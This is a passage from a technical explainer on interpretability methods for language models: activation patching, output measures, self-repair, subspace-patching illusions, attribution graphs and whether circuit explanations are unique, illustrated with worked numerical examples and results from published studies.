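Repeating this for every head and MLP gives a map of where the difference between "Tuesday" and "Monday" affected the answer.

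The map covers only that difference. Both prompts are in English and ask a yes/no question about a museum, so patching a component that deals with those shared features changes little. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) presents this as an advantage over ablation. If a researcher ablates a component while the model completes "The Colosseum is in", the answer may change because the component handled the landmark, the language or the fact that the sentence is about a location. With patching, the researcher can isolate the landmark by using activations from "The Louvre is in", or the language by using activations from an Italian version of the sentence.

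Patching between two prompts can miss a component that is essential to the answer if that component does the same thing in both runs. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds components that distinguish the two politicians, but not those that make the answer a country.

### Restoring an answer and breaking it

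The museum experiment put a clean activation into a corrupted run, which tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the answer. A researcher can also put a corrupted activation into a clean run, which tests whether the original activation was necessary. The two experiments can give different results for the same component.

Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of an invented model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron raises the logit of "Prize" when it finds both words there. The corrupted prompt consists of random words. In the corrupted run, restoring the neuron's output from the clean run brings back "Prize", but restoring the head's output doesn't, because "Peace" is still missing. Someone who ran only this experiment would conclude that the head played no part, but corrupting the head's output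 in the clean run stops the model from producing "Prize".

The opposite mistake can happen when either of two components is enough to produce the answer. If two heads both carry "Tuesday" to the last position and a later MLP needs only one of them, corrupting either head alone leaves the answer intact, but restoring either one would reveal its role.

A successful restoration also gives little evidence of where the model computed the result, because an activation from a late layer already contains the results of every earlier layer that fed into it. In the extreme case, restoring the final running vector at the last position restores the whole next-token distribution for any model and any prompt, because the model computes the logits from that vector alone. Researchers can separate the steps with path patching, in which the replaced activation reaches only one chosen later component.

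### Choosing the corruption

Earlier work on factual recall used random noise in place of a second prompt. Meng and colleagues (2022) added noise to the subject's vectors, such as those for "The Eiffel Tower", and then restored activations to see which ones brought back the right answer. They concluded that the model recalls facts in its middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject.

Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts. With noise, the effect of restoring the MLPs at the last subject token had a clear peak around layer 16. When they instead swapped the subject for a similar one, such as "The Colosseum", the peak almost disappeared. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with swapped subjects.

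Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise does more than remove information about the subject, because such inputs never occurred in the model's training. Their evidence comes from another task, in which the model completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". The right answer is "Mary", and in GPT-2 Small a few attention heads called name movers copy the name to the last position. On clean prompts, these heads gave "Mary" 0.58 of their attention on average. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the heads behaved in the same way but attended to "John". When they added noise to the second "John" instead, attention split between the names, with 0.26 on one and 0.21 on the other.

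Zhang and Nanda then restored the outputs of the heads that normally direct the name movers. This closed the whole gap after the swap (1.04 on the scale above) but only about half of it after noise (0.49), so noise had disrupted something that restoring those heads did not repair. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative. Noise also doesn't always exaggerate the peak. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, swapping tokens produced a sharper peak than noise did.

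Even among well-formed prompts, the results depend on which words are changed. Replacing the second "John" revealed at most one of the three name movers, while changing the first "John" and "Mary" revealed all three with almost every technique. Each change removes different information, and the resulting map shows which components matter for that information.

The original factual-recall maps also came from restoring several neighbouring layers at once. With windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, Zhang and Nanda found peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as those from patching each layer separately and adding the effects. Such a peak is the effect of restoring the whole group of layers, not just the middle one.

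### Measuring the change by probability or by margin

All these experiments change something inside the model, but researchers measure the effect on the next-token distribution. Internal explanations based on patching therefore depend on an output measure, and a different measure can make different components look important.

Suppose restoring a component adds 2 to the margin between YES and NO. If the margin starts at −2, the probability of YES rises from 12 to 50 per cent. If it starts at 4, the probability rises from 98.2 to 99.8 per cent. The component adds the same amount to the margin in both cases, but measured by probability it looks more than twenty times as important in the first.

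In Zhang and Nanda's factual-recall experiment, the choice of measure affected the main conclusion. They added up the effects of restoring MLPs across all layers and divided the total for the last subject token by the total for the middle subject tokens:

| Corruption of the subject | Ratio by probability | Ratio by margin |
|---|---|---|
| Swap for a similar subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Random noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

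The claim that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly at the last subject token depends heavily on the measure. When subjects are swapped, the last token looks far more important than the middle ones if the effect is measured by probability, but only slightly more important if it is measured by the margin. When noise is used instead of swapped subjects, and the effect is measured by the margin, the middle tokens look more important than the last.

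The shape of the softmax function probably explains part of the difference. Suppose the corrupted margin is −6 and two patches raise it by 2 and by 5. The answer's probability starts at 0.2 per cent and rises to 1.8 per cent with the first patch and 27 per cent with the second. The second patch therefore has 2.5 times the effect of the first in logits but about 17 times the effect in probability. Probability tends to exaggerate the strongest patch when the answer starts out very unlikely.

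Measuring probability can also cause researchers to miss components that suppress the right answer. GPT-2 Small has two heads that lower the logit of the correct name in the John and Mary task. If a researcher restores one of them in a corrupted run, the correct name should become less likely. But after Zhang and Nanda swapped the names, its average probability was already 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. They counted a head as important if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which required a drop of 0.027. They therefore missed one suppressing head that lowered the probability by 0.022, most of the remaining 0.03. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability before patching was only 0.0005, and neither head was detectable. Both heads were detectable in both experiments using the logit margin, because a logit can keep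 falling when the probability is close to zero.

Zhang and Nanda recommend the margin for this reason, and also because it ignores a head that raises the logits of all names equally. This suits a question such as why the model preferred "Mary" to "John", but a researcher asking why the model produced a name at all may want to find such a head. That researcher can use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one whole distribution is from another. Probability is also a legitimate measure of how much likelier a component made the answer, as long as the researcher reports the starting probability.

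### Self-repair

Even with a good measure, ablating a component can change the output by much less than the component contributed. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of YES, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. Later parts of the model must have made up the other 0.3. Researchers call this self-repair.

When a researcher ablates a component, later components can make up part of its lost contribution. McGrath and colleagues (2023) observed this in Chinchilla 7B and named it the Hydra effect. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, later components made up about 70% of the loss in those experiments, so the measured effect of an ablation would be only about 30% of the component's contribution. They think that this is usually still enough to notice an important component, but it would be a poor estimate of how much the component contributes. In the John and Mary task, other heads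 likewise start to copy the right name when a researcher ablates a name mover.

Rushing and Nanda (2024) traced part of self-repair to layer normalisation. Removing a large contribution can shorten the running vector, and the rescaling step then enlarges everything that remains. They traced another part to a few late MLP neurons that counteract an earlier head's output and do so less when that head is removed. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

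Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) disagree in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They argue that the later components respond to the earlier one all the time, and that an ablation changes the signal they respond to rather than switching them on.

They tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53 to 57 per cent of the total margin between the true and false answers. Ahmad and colleagues set these neurons to a series of values on a scale that they call the dose, $\lambda$. If a neuron's activation is $a$ on a statement and $a'$ on a matching statement with the opposite truth value, then setting it to $v$ corresponds to the dose

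$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}.$$

The dose is 1 at the original activation, −1 at the activation for the opposite statement and 0 at the midpoint, $m$. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false counterpart, so that $m$ is 4. Setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of $2 \times 4 / (-4) = -2$. The researcher meant to delete the signal but has pushed the neuron well past its value on the false statement. Replacing the activation with an average of 4.5 gives a dose of 0.25, which leaves a quarter of the signal in place. These two common ablations are therefore different experiments, and their strength varies from prompt to prompt in ways the researcher did not choose.

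Within the range from −1 to 1, the contribution $E_r$ of most later components changed roughly in a straight line with the dose:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

A component with a negative slope $\gamma_r$ opposes the earlier neuron, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight. For example, an invented counterweight with $\text{own}_r = 0.5$ and $\gamma_r = -1.5$ contributes −1 to the margin in the unmodified model, 0.5 at a dose of 0 and 2 at a dose of −1. It follows the same rule in all three cases, but someone who compared only the first value with one of the others would think it had started compensating for the intervention.

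Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with a median error of 9 per cent of each component's range. In the John and Mary task, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

This changes what the figures of 0.5 and 0.2 mean. If a backup component was idle until the ablation, the head supplied 0.5 in the original run, and 0.2 understates its contribution. If a counterweight was already subtracting 0.3 because the head was active, the head's net effect in the original run was 0.2, and the ablation measured it correctly. In both cases, the ablation correctly shows that the logit would have been 0.2 lower without the head, but it can't show which description fits the original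 run. Distinguishing them requires measuring the later components before the ablation and at several doses.

The evidence for counterweights is good on this task, but it covers a narrow range of behaviour. Ahmad and colleagues studied a single answer token and chose mostly components whose output promotes or suppresses words about truth and falsehood. They acknowledge that the prediction test shows that the response is smooth, and that other smooth curves might fit as well as a line. They also report that rescaling explains at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation they checked. This doesn't refute Rushing and Nanda, because swapping an activation for its opposite doesn't necessarily shorten the running vector as deleting it can. For now, a standing response seems a better default explanation than a backup that switches on, but it is too early to say it is the only explanation.

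### Patching one direction inside an activation

A researcher may also want to know which part of an activation carries a piece of information. Many researchers expect that information to lie along a direction, that is, a weighted combination of the activation's numbers. They can patch a direction alone. If $\mathbf{v}$ is a direction of length 1, and $\mathbf{h}_A$ and $\mathbf{h}_B$ are the activations on prompts $A$ and $B$, patching from $A$ into $B$ gives

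$$\mathbf{h}_B^{\text{patched}} = \mathbf{h}_B + \left(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{h}_A - \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{h}_B\right)\mathbf{v}.$$

Distributed alignment search (DAS), a 2023 method, finds the direction $\mathbf{v}$ by training it until the patch changes the output as the researcher intended.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can succeed along a direction that the model doesn't use. Their simplest example is a network with three neurons that copies its input $x$ to its output $y$:

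$$\mathbf{h} = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 0 \times h_1 + 2 \times h_2 + 1 \times h_3 = x.$$

The first neuron holds the input but does not affect the output. The second would affect the output, but it is always zero. Only the third carries the input to the output.

Now suppose that $x$ is 1 and a researcher patches from a run in which it was 5, along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which combines the first two neurons and leaves out the third. The hidden activation changes from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, as if the input had been 5. The third neuron, which normally carries the input to the output, is unchanged. The output changes because the patch uses the first neuron's difference between the runs to set the second neuron to 2, a value that the second neuron never takes for any input.

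Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on the John and Mary task. They trained DAS to find a direction for the order of the two names in the MLP of layer 8, which earlier experiments had found to contribute little. They measured how much of the margin in favour of the right name each patch removed:

| Patched part | Margin removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
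| Same direction, without the part that the output ignores | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the running vector | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, without the part that the name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole running vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The learned MLP direction removed almost half of the margin, but replacing the entire MLP activation slightly strengthened the right answer. Most of the effect also disappeared when Makelov and colleagues dropped the part of the direction that can't reach the output. They even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the direction reflects something the MLP had learned. The direction in the running vector passed the same checks, and they regard it as faithful.

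### Whether the illusion is an illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that the test also rejects good explanations. They applied it to the third neuron in the example, which Makelov and colleagues accept as the true carrier. The direction $(0, 0, 1)$ also has a part that does not affect the output, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$. Patching along the remaining part, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the output changes by only 20 per cent of the intended amount.

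That figure depends on keeping the remaining part at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define patching for directions of length 1. Stretching $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$ to length 1 gives an output of 5, so the third neuron passes. But the "illusory" direction also passes, because its remaining part points the same way. At the reduced length, the illusory direction keeps 40 per cent of its effect, more than the true carrier. Either way, the test doesn't distinguish the two in this example, so Wu and colleagues are right that it can't define an illusion on its own. It probably works better on a real MLP, whose output has hundreds of numbers, so different directions can leave different remaining parts.

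Wu and colleagues also object to the output measure. The learned MLP direction changed only 4.2 per cent of the answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They point out that lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the margin without changing the answer. This is a fair warning about percentages of a margin, but the average margin in the disputed result was about 3.5, so removing 46.7 per cent of it is a substantial reduction of roughly 1.6. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components often share a task, and that three with an effect of this size would change the answer.

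Wu and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts. Such a direction may only learn to produce one particular answer, and there is no evidence that it works for other facts. This criticism doesn't apply to the John and Mary experiment, which Makelov and colleagues tested on new names and sentence templates.

Both groups conclude that the layer 8 MLP contributes little to the John and Mary task and that the running vector after layer 8 carries the order of the names. They disagree about whether the effect in the MLP is an illusion or a fact about the geometry of activations that deserves study. "Illusion" is the more useful description for someone who wants to know what produced the model's answer, because the model gave that answer without the patch.

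### Why a part can have more effect than the whole

In the table, even the direction that Makelov and colleagues regard as faithful removed more of the margin than the whole running vector did, 140.7 against 123.6 per cent. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that the effects of patching each perpendicular part of an activation add up approximately to the effect of patching the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts have a combined effect in the opposite direction.

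In the three-neuron network, the effects of patching three perpendicular directions separately add up exactly to the effect of patching the whole hidden activation. Changing the input from 1 to 5 raises the output by 4, and so does patching the whole activation. Patching only the third neuron also raises it by 4, as does patching only the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. Patching only the remaining direction, $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, lowers it by 4. DAS could select either of the first two directions, since each has the full effect.

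A smaller example shows how training can produce an excess. Suppose the activation has two numbers, the output is their sum, and switching prompts changes the activation by $(1, 0)$. Patching either the whole activation or only the direction of the actual change changes the output by 1. But patching the direction halfway between $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ changes the output by 1.207, because it also changes the second number, which switching prompts does not change. The perpendicular direction contributes −0.207 and would cancel the excess. Training that rewards larger effects will lead to the halfway direction, even though the direction of the actual change better describes the difference between the prompts.

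If the output is the second number alone, patching the whole activation has no effect, but patching only the direction halfway between $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ has an effect of 0.5. This is the simplest form of the illusion that Makelov and colleagues describe, and the same arithmetic produces both cases.

Tanyel and Ayvaz examined fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. Just before the output, DAS with its usual training objective had a larger effect than swapping the whole activation on almost all tasks. When Qwen2.5-0.5B judged a movie review, for example, swapping a single learned direction moved the margin three times as far as switching the whole prompt. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the objective, training DAS to match the effect of the whole activation instead of to produce the largest possible effect.

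Inside the network, DAS also had a larger effect than the whole activation at most of the places tested, including some where patching the whole activation had no significant effect. Ranking methods by effect size will therefore favour those that train for large effects. The approximation is less accurate when a patch changes the activation a lot, but the comparison with the whole activation doesn't depend on it, since a researcher can run both patches. By this standard, the extra 17 percentage points from the faithful direction in GPT-2 Small are no reason to prefer it to the whole running vector. Other evidence supports that direction, such as its similarity to the direction the name movers are most sensitive to.

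### When a patching result is faithful

If patching a head closes 60 per cent of the gap between the two museum prompts, this shows the effect only for these prompts, this corruption and this measure. Researchers usually want to conclude that the model answered YES because the head carried the word "Tuesday" to the last position. That explanation is faithful only if the word is the only difference between the prompts that could affect the answer. To show how the model handles opening days in general, researchers need to test many pairs of prompts with different wording.

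The replacement should also be an activation that the model produces on ordinary text. Patching in activations from a well-formed prompt comes closest, although the resulting mixture of clean and corrupted activations may still be one that the model never produces by itself. If a researcher has to use an ablation, getting the same result at several strengths makes it less likely that an extreme value caused it.

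An experiment has to break the answer to show that the head was necessary, and restore it to show that the head was sufficient. If ablating the head changes nothing, the head may still have contributed, because another component may carry the same information or later ones may compensate. To rule this out, the researcher has to ablate the possible substitutes together with the head. The components found this way may still not make up a complete circuit.

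The output measure has to match the claim. The margin between YES and NO is suitable for explaining why the model preferred YES. A claim that the head decided the answer also requires evidence that changing the head makes the model prefer NO, because the margin can shift a lot while YES remains more likely than NO.

A learned direction also has to work on prompts that the researcher didn't use to train it, and the researcher needs to compare its effect with that of the whole activation at the same place. If the direction changes the answer and the whole activation doesn't, the researcher has found a way to steer the model but has no evidence that the model used that direction for its original answer.

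## Circuits, and whether a behaviour has only one

Patching one component at a time gives a list of parts that matter to an answer. A researcher who proposes a circuit goes further, claiming that a set of components, joined by particular connections, carries out the behaviour and that the rest of the model adds little. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, point out that such research tacitly assumes each behaviour has only one such explanation. If several circuits pass the same tests, a published circuit may be only one of many possible explanations of the model's output.

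### Finding and scoring a circuit

The search treats the model as a graph. Each attention head and MLP is a node, and an edge runs from each component to every later component that reads what it added to the running vector. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads and 12 MLPs, but Mahale (2026) counts 32,491 edges in the model's graph in *Explanation Multiplicity*.

Nobody can test every subset of that many edges, so researchers score each edge separately. They can patch an edge and measure how the margin changes, or they can estimate the change from a gradient, which is much cheaper. If a component's activation is $a$ in the clean run and $a'$ in the corrupted run, and $m$ is the margin, the estimated effect of the swap is

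$$(a' - a)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}.$$

They then keep the highest-scoring edges, either up to a fixed number or until the circuit reproduces enough of the behaviour.

To check the result, they ablate everything outside the circuit and see how much of the margin survives. The usual faithfulness score is

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{ablated}}}{m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{ablated}}},$$

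where $m_{\text{full}}$ is the margin of the unmodified model, $m_{\text{ablated}}$ the margin with every component ablated, and $m_{\text{circuit}}$ the margin with only the circuit intact. For the museum question, suppose that these are 2.0, 0.2 and 1.7. The score is $1.5/1.8 = 0.83$, so the circuit recovers 83 per cent of the margin that the ablation removed.

Suppose those ablations used average activations from prompts with equal numbers of YES and NO answers. A second researcher instead uses averages from prompts that the model mostly answered YES. The model now has a margin of 1.0 even with everything ablated, and the circuit raises it only to 1.2. The same circuit in the same model therefore scores $0.2/1.0 = 0.20$. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders found in 2024 that scores for real circuits are highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant choices. Mahale summarises their conclusion as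 saying that a score depends on the researcher's method as well as the circuit.

The score can also exceed 1 or fall below 0, as Barez and colleagues note. A circuit that omits the heads suppressing the right answer might reach a margin of 2.6 under the first ablation and score 1.33, although it describes the model less accurately than a circuit that scores 1.

A high score shows that the circuit is sufficient under that ablation, but not that it is necessary. Barez and colleagues warn that few circuits are strictly both, because models often have redundant pathways. If either of two heads can carry "Tuesday" to the last position, two researchers could each publish a circuit containing a different one, and both could score well.

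### Attribution graphs

Heads and MLPs are large units that do many unrelated jobs. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built circuits from smaller ones. The team, at the AI company Anthropic, trained a second network to reproduce the outputs of a model's MLPs using features. A feature is a unit that is zero most of the time and often responds to something a person can name, such as a number ending in 6. Each feature reads the running vector at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output there and at every later layer. If $\mathbf{x}^{\ell}$ is the running vector that the MLP at layer $\ell$ reads, then

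$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,\mathbf{x}^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}.$$

Here $\mathbf{a}^{\ell}$ holds the feature activations, $\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}$ is the reconstructed MLP output, and the matrices $W$ are learned. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training penalises reconstruction errors, and it also penalises active features so that only a few are active at a time.

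Replacing the MLPs with the features gives a replacement model. The largest replacement for an 18-layer test model had 10 million features, and its most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original got right with a confidence below 80 per cent, so the two models may agree more often on easier text. Even so, a replacement whose top token differs half the time can't be trusted by itself to explain the original.

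Researchers adjust the feature-based replacement model for each prompt by adding error terms, which supply whatever the features failed to reconstruct, and by fixing the attention weights and layer-normalisation factors at their values from the original run. The adjusted model produces exactly the original logits on that prompt. This agreement is no evidence of faithfulness, because the error terms would guarantee it for any set of features.

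With these values fixed, the input to each feature or logit is a sum of contributions. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight connecting the two. A feature with an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.4 to the logit of YES adds 1.2 to that logit. Following the largest edges backwards from the answer gives an attribution graph.

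Tracing stops at error terms, because nothing in the graph explains them. In one graph that Ameisen and colleagues present as representative, 61 per cent of the influence on the output could be traced through features back to the prompt. A more lenient measure, which counts each explained step even if the full path is broken, was 80 per cent. Readers see a smaller graph, because the default pruning removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and about a fifth of the explained behaviour.

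Researchers treat the graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the original model. Across pairs of features, the influence the graph predicted had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the earlier feature. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the original model and the adjusted replacement model, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged considerably over further layers. A single step in a graph is therefore better supported than a long chain of steps. The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), reports that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried, and that the published examples come from those successes.

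Fixing the attention weights also left a large gap, because the graphs could show which information a head moved but not why the head attended to its source. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from October 2024, completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph traced this to the earlier "Sally" but did not show why the model attended to that word. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt but did not show how the model identified option B as correct.

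*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) filled part of this gap four months later. Kamath and colleagues approximate the query and the key behind a head's score as sums of features, so the score splits into contributions from pairs of features. In the "Sally" example, one important pair involved features for the name of an aunt or uncle. When they removed these features from the key at "Sally" in 3 to 10 per cent of the heads, the model predicted generic aunts' names instead. The method explains the score for each position but doesn't automatically show why one position scored higher than the others.

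### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Attribution graphs have been most informative about simple addition, where researchers can check how a feature responds to all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. For "36+59=", Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku used parallel paths. One path estimated the size of the sum, combining "about 36" and "about 60" into "about 92". Another handled the last digits, with a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" leading to "ends in 5". Together they give the right answer, 95, which is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

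They tested this by setting groups of features to the negative of their original values. Reversing the features for the final 6 disrupted the last-digit path and left the size estimate mostly intact. The model then answered 98, which has the original tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Reversing the features for the final 9 gave 91, although by the same reasoning the answer should have been 92. The account was right about which part of the answer would change, but not always about the new digit.

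A test on a different kind of prompt supports the account more strongly. The "6 plus 9" feature was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year of publication. The year is the volume number plus 1959, so 36 + 1959 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

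Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, "carried the 1" and then added the tens. The graph for the 95 in that conversation contained the same kinds of features as the graph for the shorter prompt, and showed no carrying. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add by a separate process. The results of the interventions support the parallel paths over the schoolbook explanation, even though that explanation is plausible and gives the right sum.

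Even so, the features may not be the only good description of those paths. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three other models represent numbers along a helix, which combines position on a line with positions around circles. They propose that the models add with a "Clock" algorithm. On a dial with ten marks, for example, each unit is 36 degrees, so 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. The angles add up to 540 degrees, or 180 after a full turn, which is the position of 5.

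Ameisen and colleagues regard their features as essentially high- and low-precision versions of the same method, although some features don't fit the circular description. They also say that features are not guaranteed to be the simplest way to divide up the computation. The two accounts may be compatible in this case, but in a small enough network researchers can look for explanations that conflict.

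### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, a function whose output is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit. There are also several formulas for XOR that always give the same output by different intermediate steps. One is "A or B, but not both", and another is "only A, or only B":

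| A | B | A or B | Both | Only A | Only B | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Eighty-five circuits gave the right answer on all the test data when run alone. On average, there were 536 ways to interpret a circuit's neurons as logical steps consistent with the activations, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

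They also searched in the opposite direction, starting with two formulas and looking for neurons that might compute each one's intermediate steps. A match passed only if swapping those neurons' values between inputs changed the output exactly as the formula predicted. They found 159 ways to match a formula to neurons, including perfect matches for both formulas. So the kind of intervention test researchers use on language models can support two different algorithms in the same network.

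As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started with formulas. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four functions.

These totals probably exaggerate the disagreement. A circuit passed if it gave the right answers, so circuits with very different margins could both pass, and one passing circuit could be another with a superfluous connection added. But this doesn't explain the successful matches for two formulas, because the formulas are different accounts of what the network computed. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models may behave differently, and argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger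 scale has to show why.

### Different analyses of the same language model

Mahale investigated whether two competent analysts would explain GPT-2 Small's behaviour on the John and Mary task in the same way. He was motivated by European Union law, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document the system's logic. He ran 15,840 analyses that varied seven choices, including the ablation, the output measure, the corrupted prompts and the rule for circuit size, with every option taken from a published implementation. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, and fixed code turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the model the behaviour was located and how widely it was spread.

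The most common statement, from 41 per cent of these analyses, attributed the behaviour to a widely distributed circuit mainly in the early layers. The next, from 28 per cent, attributed it to a sparse circuit mainly in the late layers. The median pair of circuits shared only 4 per cent of their edges. Fixing one choice at a time helped only a little:

| Analyses compared | Pairs with different statements |
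|---|---|
| All | 73.2% |
| Same ablation | 70.1% |
| Same output measure | 59.4% |
| Same circuit size, statement about layers only | 27.1% |
| Random circuits of the same size, statement about layers only | 38.2% |

The last two rows show that the discovered circuits contain some information about the model, since they disagree less than random ones.

Much of the disagreement in the fourth row comes from circuits that hardly work. A third of the circuits had only ten edges, and pairs of these account for almost nine-tenths of the disagreements between circuits of equal size. Accuracy rose from 51 to 95 per cent as circuits grew, so the smallest did little better than guessing between the two names. They are poor explanations and shouldn't count as serious alternatives.

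But removing them would not solve the problem. Among circuits of equal size with between 100 and 2,000 edges, 43 to 58 per cent of pairs still gave different statements. Circuits with 5,000 edges or more always agreed, but so did random circuits of that size, because a circuit that large includes nearly every head and MLP.

Mahale also tested whether the circuits were interchangeable versions of one mechanism. If they were, they should get the same examples right and wrong, but their agreement was barely above chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The study covers one task in one small model from 2019, so the percentages may not apply to current models.

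### Disjoint groups of neurons that change the answer

People often demonstrate a circuit by changing a few neurons and watching the answer change. The interpretability company Goodfire removed 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B, and the model then named Simba instead of Scar as the killer in a riddle about *The Lion King*. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) examined how many neurons in such a group are needed. He selected 12 neurons for each question in smaller models and tested all 4,096 subsets.

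The questions had two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" Yavuz replaced the activations of the 12 neurons with their activations on the first step alone, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" The model then preferred the intermediate answer (Simba in this example) on 10 of 11 questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 10 of 11 in Llama-3.2-1B and 8 of 10 in Gemma-3-1B. Replacing random neurons never had this effect. For the *Lion King* question, replacing subsets of 4, 8 and 7 neurons respectively was enough to change the answer to Simba.

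In many cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. Of the questions whose answers the full group changed, this happened on 3 of 10 in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B. Such subsets were more common when the model had low confidence in its original answer, existing in 13 of 15 cases with an original margin below 4 but only 4 of 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results and calls the pattern exploratory.

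Simple arithmetic could explain the disjoint subsets. Suppose that replacing each of 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5. If the margin is 2, any five neurons are enough to reverse the answer, and many pairs of such sets share no neuron. If the margin is 4, reversing the answer takes nine neurons, and any two sets of nine out of 12 must overlap. The same account, that each of the 12 neurons contributes 0.5, covers both cases. In the experiments, the sum of the neurons' separate effects predicted a subset's effect fairly well, though it was usually somewhat too high. Disjoint subsets therefore show that no single small group was indispensable, but they are weaker evidence of conflicting explanations than the two XOR formulas.

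Chen and colleagues provide stronger evidence that different circuits can explain the same task. Yavuz reports that they found structurally different circuits in large language models, all of which were sparse and faithful by the usual tests.

### Whether prediction and control are enough

One reply to these results is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique. Méloux and colleagues present this as a pragmatic position, in which an explanation is good if it helps people predict or control what a model does. They apply it to the dispute between Makelov and colleagues and Wu and colleagues over learned directions, and suggest that the two sides wanted explanations for different purposes.

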